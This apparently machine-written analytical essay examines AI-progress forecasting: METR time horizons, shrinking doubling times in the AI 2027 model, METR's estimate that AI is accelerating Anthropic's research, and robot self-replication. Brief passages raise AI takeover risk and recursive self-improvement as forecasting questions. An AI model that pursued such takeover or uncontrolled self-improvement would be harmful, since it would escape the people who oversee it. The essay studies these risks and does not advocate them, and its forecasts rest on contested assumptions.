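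The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rose by less than a third. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8-fold over the same period. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore holds at both success rates, but the gap widened about threefold at 80% and only about 1.5-fold at 50%. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. METR, by contrast, finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates on its tasks.

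OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would take, whereas many of METR's task times come from timing people. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. In the September report, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November percentages are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

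Errors in these records could make progress look larger or smaller than it is. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so a classifier may count too many successes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate will understate progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain since March may come from such changes.

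The type of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences in length may explain some of this gap, but doubling a task's length lowered success by only 11 percentage points in October.

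Google's nine-minute figure is harder to check. Naam took it from a chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved. These findings fit a short horizon on real tasks, but they would also fit a long horizon on tasks that weren't limiting the pace of research.

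METR had warned of two likely causes of this gap before Naam measured it. METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and an expert who already knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, messier tasks could plausibly explain the remaining factor of 3.3.

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a constant gap would delay the forecast by only 18 or 19 months. But the gap was growing during the period OpenAI's records cover, so a forecaster who uses a fixed delay has to explain why it would stop growing. Until someone explains this, company records are the better guide to when AI could take over research at those companies, even though METR measures its own tasks more carefully.

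### Where on the line an ability begins

Yudkowsky and Soares think the conversion fails for a more basic reason, which is that nobody knows at what point on the graph a system becomes able to kill everyone. Their example on the If Anyone Builds It website is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. Nobody could have calculated beforehand how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess, so researchers had to run the model to find out. Better algorithms can also make the graph irrelevant, because the same amount of computation then produces a more capable system.

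Reassuring forecasts have this problem as much as alarming ones do. Someone who considers a system safe because its horizon is a week and a catastrophe supposedly takes a month is relying on a threshold that nobody has measured.

The argument is too strong for abilities that have already begun to appear. Under the ECI's formula, a system with 140 points scores 5% on a benchmark with difficulty D = 170 and steepness α = 0.1. Once researchers have seen a few low scores, they can estimate D and predict that a system with 170 points will score 50%. If the best systems gain 14 points a year, they will reach 50% about two years after scoring 5%. In general, this interval is ln 19 / (14α) years, so researchers would have only about eight months of warning for an ability that emerges more sharply, with α = 0.3.

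Before that, researchers have nothing to fit a curve to. A system with 100 points would score 0.1% on the first benchmark, so it would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test. Researchers would see the same zeros whether D were 170 or 300. They may never get even this much warning of a dangerous ability, because nobody can safely test whether a system could take over the world.

Erdil agrees that current performance is a poor guide to tasks AI cannot yet do, but he concludes that extrapolation makes people expect too little. He argues that forecasters who start from what AI does now tend to imagine the same thing but better. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which had become some of AI's main uses by 2025.

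Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu used estimates that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. If AI cuts their cost by 15%, productivity in them rises by about 18%, and 4.6% of 18% is 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models. But if new abilities raised the 20% to 60% and cheaper systems raised the 23% to 80%, the same arithmetic would give about 8%, even with no increase in the saving per task.

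Erdil's examples show that lists of what AI can do go out of date quickly, but not that any particular missing ability will arrive soon. He chose forecasts that had proved too cautious, whereas Bostrom's expected wait for human-level software after supercomputers reached 10^14 operations per second proved too short. Erdil considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level.

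He does make one testable prediction, which is that AI should reach human level first where it has more data than people and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms. Scientific reasoning should therefore come before the perception and movement that people find effortless. Consistent with this, Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. METR's finding that AI systems design useless tests of AI fits less well, since designing good experiments is also part of scientific reasoning.

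Genewein and colleagues are similarly cautious about how computing power translates into capability. If each new ability takes several times as much effective compute as the last, exponential growth in compute brings new abilities at a steady pace. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either relationship, or anything in between, is possible, so even with a perfect forecast of effective compute in 2036, we would not know how many new abilities to expect.

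### Measuring beyond human performance

METR's time horizon stops measuring further gains in capability at about the point where superintelligence begins. An AGI that succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can do would have an infinite 50% horizon, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* quotes METR's warning that an infinite horizon "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". A system that barely matches human experts would have the same horizon as one that far exceeds them.

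An exponential trend never reaches an infinite time horizon, so someone who extends METR's straight line must either choose a finite length to call AGI or assume that the line will eventually bend upwards.

DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which can be converted into a finite task length in more than one way. If 20,000 experts each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 400 million hours over the decade, which is ten million times the 40-hour horizon of September 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend would reach that length in September 2033. Counting the ten years only once, as 20,000 hours of work on one problem, gives May 2029 instead. METR's measure gives no reason to choose either date, since it is based on one person doing one coherent task. An organisation can also do tasks that no individual could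 do in any length of time, such as combining the knowledge of specialists in fifty fields, and these tasks have no length on METR's scale.

Some measures still work above human level. Chess players have ratings based on their results against one another, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. The best programs are rated around 3,600 and the human record is 2,882, so the programs should score over 98% of the points against the highest-rated human in history. Ratings can also still rank programs that no person can beat. Likewise, proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof that no mathematician was able to find.

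Both depend on a clear standard of success. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on why people become true experts in only some occupations. Weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians do well because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers do badly because their cases differ and they may never learn the right answer. Sotala argues that AI also has to learn from regularities in the world. If so, where people lack feedback, AI will often lack it too, and so will anyone trying to measure whether AI has surpassed human experts. Surpassing them also means much less in a field where experts are barely better than novices.

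Critics of superintelligence have argued that the world's unpredictability limits how much intelligence is useful. In some fields, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousandfold is about ten doublings. More intelligence can't extend the forecast much without better measurements.

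Sotala accepts such limits but doubts that people are close to them. Psychologists had found that experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did. But in a later tournament on shorter-term questions, the best amateur forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. They also outperformed intelligence analysts with access to classified data. This suggests that average human performance was not the limit in that field.

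From this and similar evidence, Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction don't meaningfully constrain AI's abilities. He also finds no firm minimum for the time AI would take to become superhuman, and considers even days or weeks plausible. The evidence about forecasters supports the first conclusion, at least for questions like those in the tournament. It offers little support for a timeline of days or weeks, because failing to find a minimum doesn't make a very short time likely.

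## Projecting a trend when AI speeds up AI research

AI time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and people did or directed most of the research behind each doubling. If AI systems take over more of that research and do it faster, later doublings could take less time. A forecaster who extends the old rate would then predict each milestone later than it arrives. This process, in which AI systems help develop more capable systems, which then help more, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Good's "intelligence explosion" was an early version of the idea.

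Forecasters who account for AI speeding up AI research can overestimate progress. If they assume that each doubling takes a little less time than the last, their formula reaches infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the data they put into it.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose a quantity takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. In general, if the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes q times as long as the last, n doublings take

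D(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months.

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) months. When q is less than 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so an infinite number of doublings takes only D/(1 − q) months. With D = 12 and q = 0.8, that is 60 months. If each doubling instead takes 5% longer than the last, the total time has no limit, so the quantity keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

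| Number of doublings | Months if q = 0.8 | Months if q = 1 | Months if q = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 36 | 38 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | 54 | 120 | 151 |
| 20 | 59 | 240 | 397 |

With q = 0.8, the twentieth doubling takes about five days. Developers need far longer than that to train and test a new system, so growth would have to slow before the 60 months ended.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate without any feedback, because its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts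 with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who fitted a curve with ever-shorter doubling times to the total would predict infinite revenue, although the total can never grow more than tenfold a year.

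### The AI 2027 timeline model

The AI Futures Project published a model with its *AI 2027* scenario to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of the model's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters assigned about 40% probability to steady doublings and another 40% to doublings that each took 10% less time than the last.

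With those shrinking doublings, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, at about the end of 2028. A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 pointed out that this date does not depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The two main forecasters disagreed widely about the second of these. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, the formula gives these waiting times:

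| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland shifts the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. A Reddit user reran the published simulation with the horizon set to 15 nanoseconds, and its most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The simulation also varied the first doubling time and sped up development as AI improved, so some runs finished early. The median date moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used a constant doubling time.

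The rate of shrinkage, by contrast, matters a great deal. Lifland's ten-year horizon takes 51 months to reach at 5% per doubling and 28 months at 15%. The original model fixed the rate at 10% in every run that included shrinkage.

The forecasters had several reasons for expecting doublings to shrink. They thought that someone who can do a one-month task needs few extra skills to do a two-month one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as they assumed, that step takes AI about 63% as long as the step from one day to two. The physicist doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of very long jobs. The forecasters also cited the faster growth in horizons since 2024, which could equally be a one-time change to a new steady rate. They added that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. That counts against them, because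 if older models sat unreleased for longer, a chart of release dates makes progress look faster than it was. Their best reason was that the curve must eventually bend upwards to reach the infinite horizon of an AI that matches human experts, but this doesn't establish when it will bend, or by how much.

None of these reasons involves AI speeding up AI research. The model added that effect separately, so its forecasts accelerated twice.

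Lifland checked the critique for factual errors. He disagreed with much of its criticism of the method but accepted some of its points, and he agreed to drop the argument about release dates. His revised model of June 2025 let the rate of shrinkage vary. In December 2025 the project replaced it with a new model whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later, mainly because the project assumed less help from AI before that point. The physicist had not shown that doublings won't shrink. But the original model's forecast depends mostly on the value chosen for q, so a forecaster who uses it needs separate evidence about q.

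### Does twice the research give twice the result?

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours says the deciding question is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems, so the next round of research starts with a larger workforce.

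In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for the institute Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use r for the quantity that decides whether AI progress accelerates. It is the number of times output doubles when cumulative input, all the effort so far, doubles once. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and 10% of the output goes back in as new input, so input grows by two units, or 1%. When input reaches 400, output has to reach 40 for input to keep growing by 1%. If output is 50, input grows by 1.25%, and if output is 30, input grows by 0.75%.

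The link between r and q takes two steps. Doubling the quality of algorithms multiplies the cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Therefore

q = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes as long as the last and growth is exponential. The 60-month example, with q = 0.8, needs an r of about 1.47. If each doubling takes 5% longer than the last, r is 0.93. If each takes 10% less time, as in the *AI 2027* model, r is 1.18. A difference of about 0.5 between forecasters' values of r can therefore determine whether the formula reaches infinity in five years or never.

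Davidson and colleagues collect estimates from the history of several kinds of software:

| Software | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 61% |

These measure how much less computing power a program needs for the same result. Better algorithms also give AI new abilities, which raises r, but researchers need computing power for experiments, which lowers it. One estimate of r that allows for both effects is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes about 60% as long. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that better software alone would keep accelerating AI progress at about 50%, leaving aside laws and other human obstacles. A figure far from 50% would be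 hard to justify because the range for r is so wide.

They also expect r to fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. If r stayed at 1.4 for five doublings and then dropped below 1, algorithms would become 32 times better in about 42 months instead of 60, after which progress would slow. That would be a large and fast change, but it would never reach the infinity in the formula. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson thought in March 2025 that full automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and could compress as many as ten.

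### The rising cost of better chips

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that diminishing returns make a rapid rise to superintelligence unlikely. According to Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, he relies partly on an estimate by Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. He uses it to dispute Bostrom's claim that a roughly constant design effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months. If that had been true, smarter designers would have shortened the next doubling. In fact, it took more and more designers just to keep the doublings from getting longer.

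Thorstad is right about Bostrom, but the same figures can support the opposite conclusion about r. 80,000 Hours notes that from 1971 to 2011 investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. These increases are about 4.2 and 20 doublings, so each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of computing power. (80,000 Hours calls this a fivefold gain, but five doublings are a 32-fold gain.) Had the chip designers been programs running on the chips, their numbers could have grown a millionfold, when an 18-fold increase was enough to sustain the trend. Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5 for chips. They reduce it to 3 because people do only part of the work, double it because more computing power also trains better AI, and then lower it to about 4 because the easy ideas are running out. These adjustments are rough, but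 even a large error would leave r above 1.

A commenter on Harris's summary argued similarly from economic theory that standard growth models give accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, as long as output can buy more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad's paper replied that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, and asks for strong evidence to overcome them.

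Bottlenecks are another of those reasons. If AI did 80% of research work instantly but the other 20% continued at its old pace, research would go only five times as fast. Developers can work around some shortages, for instance by looking for algorithms that need less data, but they can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but performance at chess, Go and weather prediction has improved only linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. This is better evidence against a single enormously intelligent machine than against a huge number of competent ones. More chips can run more copies of an AI system even if they hardly make it smarter, and whether the copies speed up research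 depends on how easily they can divide the work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR looked for the effect at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

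METR estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic has been improving its models roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

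METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced it when it began in late 2025.

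Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement). He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

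Some of the public evidence is poor. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because respondents gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

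Another weakness of the index is that it covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI has tended to improve fastest. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate afterwards look like acceleration. But METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too low as well, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. In a companion review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

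### How much faster are the researchers?

When AI speeds up programmers, overall AI progress speeds up by much less. An earlier LessWrong essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

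Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to the increase in research labour it implies. She works at METR but took no part in the study. If growth in training computation has not sped up, better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Tripling the rate without extra computing power then takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

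Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, but the agreement is weak support if their answers were as unreliable as METR thought. Her result is also sensitive to the assumption about how the rate of discovery depends on labour. Tripling the rate would take 27 times as much labour if the rate were proportional to the cube root of labour, but only about five times as much if it were proportional to labour to the power of two-thirds.

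Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses the formula

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If labour and computing power both triple, progress triples, so Anthropic would need far less than a ninefold increase in labour. Counting the extra computing power separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

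The right share depends partly on what someone wants to explain. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had produced more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra computing power. But Tadepalli's distinction matters a lot for a forecast, because better algorithms can increase the supply of AI labour on the same chips, while somebody has to pay for more chips. A loop that needs both can keep shortening the doublings only while the budget grows fast enough to buy the chips.

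*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offered a simpler explanation in November 2026. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may just have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to cause it.

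This explanation fits both the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and METR's own doubts about the earlier rate. The evidence Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is keeping the pace high now, so outsiders can't weigh those reasons against this explanation. But if late reasoning training was the cause, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did, whereas the line should get steeper again if AI is speeding up its own development.

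### Extending a doubled pace

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. In the discussion under Harris's summary, one participant distinguished growth that has moved to a higher rate from growth whose rate keeps rising. China's economy grew very fast in the 2000s, at 10% a year, but its growth was not accelerating. METR's index compares one rate with another, which shows that progress has sped up but not that it will keep speeding up.

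The next table gives the progress Anthropic would make in three years, measured in years of progress at the old pace. The columns use METR's estimate of the speedup and the low and high ends of its range.

| Assumption | Speedup of 1.5 | Speedup of 1.9 | Speedup of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new pace continues | 4.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| The pace rises by the same factor every year | 11 | 24 | 91 |

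The lowest figure in the second row is higher than the highest in the first, so the choice of row matters more than METR's statistical uncertainty. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, which gives some support to the second row. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in the result. Until someone can measure a second increase in pace, a forecaster should publish both rows.

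### Friday, 13 November 2026

Hyperbolic growth has fitted a real record extremely well before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted this formula to estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, when population would become infinite.

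| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

For thirty years after its publication, the formula predicted new data well. If anything, its predictions were a little low.

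It fitted because population really had been feeding its own growth. For most of history, the supply of food limited the number of people. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with more ways to farm it better, so doubling the population more than doubled the number of people it could support. In the terms Davidson and colleagues use, r was above 1. By their rounded figures, world population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years, then 140, 60 and 40. (The ancient figures are guesses, and a factor of two matters little to a curve that spans so much time.)

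The loop broke because families had fewer children as they became richer, so a larger economy no longer produced a proportionally larger population. 80,000 Hours gives this as the reason economic growth has been steady for the past century instead of accelerating. Technology kept improving, and new ideas may have been as valuable as ever, but they no longer increased the number of people looking for the next ones.

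The growth rate was an earlier sign of the formula's failure than the total population. In 1990 the formula's population was within 6% of the real one, but the formula required growth of 2.7% a year and the actual rate was about 1.7%. For AI, the corresponding measure is how much of each improvement goes back into research. Unlike parents in the population case, AI companies have a commercial reason to reinvest their gains, but a shortage of computing power for experiments or a legal limit on automated research could still break this feedback loop.

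### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what other signs people should see if computers were about to push economic growth towards infinity. In his model, whether computers can do this depends on how easily they can replace other inputs, especially workers. Suppose computing makes up 10% of the cost of a product. If the maker can't replace anything else with it, free computing would cut the total cost by only 10%, and further improvements would make no difference. If the maker can keep replacing workers with computers, computing makes up a growing share of production, and better computers speed up the whole economy.

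Nordhaus tested this with ordinary economic statistics. If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should speed up, capital should take a rising share of national income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. The data failed most of these tests. A few trends were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

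He published the final version in 2021, so his data came from before the boom in AI spending. Anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures, without access to a company's private records. But the tests would detect a takeover of the wider economy much sooner than a speedup within AI research. Anthropic could double or triple the pace at which it improves its models without visibly changing a nation's productivity.

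## Projecting the growth of machines that build machines

AI research can speed up inside a few data centres, but a country's physical output can't grow much faster without more factories and more people to work in them. Some forecasters expect AI to remove the need for workers. Robots would then staff the factories that make robots, and output could grow as fast as robots could build more factories and robots.

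A self-replicating machine is a machine, factory or industrial system that can produce a working copy of itself. Nobody has built an industrial one, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters know how fast the number of robots has grown while people have built them. To estimate how fast it would grow if robots built them, forecasters have had to use engineering designs, industrial accounts and comparisons with animals.

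### From von Neumann to a factory on the Moon

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself without an endless regress. A machine that builds from plans seems to need plans of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plans, and so on. Von Neumann's machine has four parts: a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs the other two, and a description of all three. The constructor follows the description to build a new machine. The copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as information to copy.

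*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes the objection that a constructor able to build anything is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication. A factory only has to build itself. But von Neumann wanted more than copying, which even crystals do. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the least complexity that would let machines evolve. His first model also left out most of an industrial engineer's concerns, because the machine took ready-made parts from a store.

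In 1980, a NASA summer study in Santa Clara, California, considered how machines that build machines would get their parts. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes one project from the study, a factory on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" factory, which would grow and then copy itself within a year, using only lunar materials and established ways of processing them.

The chapter has a long discussion of closure, the share of a self-replicating system's parts, materials and energy that the system supplies for itself. The team wrote that demonstrating full closure would require listing every part of the factory, down to the screws and washers, and then showing that the factory could make all of them in the right numbers within the year. The team argued that this was plausible but did not compile the list.

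*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, describes the example that made self-replicating plants attractive. The planners wanted a million tons of solar cells, which a 100-ton plant that could not copy itself would have needed 6,000 years to make. If the number of plants instead doubled every year, there would be 4,096 after 12 years, and together they could finish the job in another 18 months. The saving depends on the one-year replication time, which was a design target and not a measurement.

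*Advanced automation for space missions*, a summary of the study, discusses the technologies NASA would need to make such missions feasible "by the century's end". By then, nobody had built a lunar factory or a prototype of one. A conference abstract, *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), proposes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself.

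### Reasoning from physical law

The engineer Eric Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he used established physics and chemistry to analyse molecular machines that nobody yet knew how to build. He chose designs he could analyse with confidence over ones that would perform best, and he left wide safety margins so that a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion. If calculations show that such a design would work, something at least as good is probably possible.

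Space flight is the classic success of this method. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the formula

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so by the rocket equation the rocket has to start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. An engineer could see from this that space flight would be hard but possible. But nobody could have calculated from the equation that the first satellite would fly in 1957, what it would cost, or that two governments preparing for nuclear war would pay for space flight.

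The lunar factory, too, could be possible and still not get built. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* supports the idea but predicts that its backers will have trouble attracting investment.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, apply the idea to the whole economy. Theirs is a rough research note for Forethought, and they are open about their low confidence in its numbers. They expect rapid growth in AI abilities to come first, because AI can learn office work from documents and recordings but needs expensive data to learn physical work. They then expect three stages:

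1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through cameras and tell them what to do next. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it and office staff moving into manual work would double it again. Davidson and Hadshar round the product down to tenfold.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots take over the remaining physical work. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories can produce everything in the network.
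3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines do the building, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

Their growth figures have quite different foundations.

| Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The world's stock of robots last doubled in 6 years | A count of robots |
| It would double in about a year with full automation | Industrial data and robot prices, adjusted by judgement |
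| The growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock | Wright's law, from other products |
| Doublings would eventually take days or weeks | Fruit flies and rats |

The first two rows diverge widely over a few decades. About 5 million industrial robots are in use today. Reaching a billion requires log₂(200), or 7.6, doublings, which would take 46 years at the present pace but less than 8 at one doubling a year.

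Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one year in two ways. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (misprinted as billions in their note). At that rate, these assets take 2.1 years to produce their own value. They treat this as the doubling time, although factories that reinvested continuously would double in 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. They expect AI management to make the process two to four times as fast, and round-the-clock work to outweigh the cost of robot labour.

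The other route starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Factories for the next generation of robots would take longer than that to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the wages of human office staff lowers it to a year or less.

The paper estimates that the first doublings would take "on the order of a year" in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. If each doubling took three years, the billionth robot would arrive after 23 years instead of 8.

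For later doublings, they use Wright's law. In the American economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of cumulative production. If robots followed that curve, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last, and there would be a billion robots in four years. As with other shrinking doubling times, the formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, a little under five years from the start.

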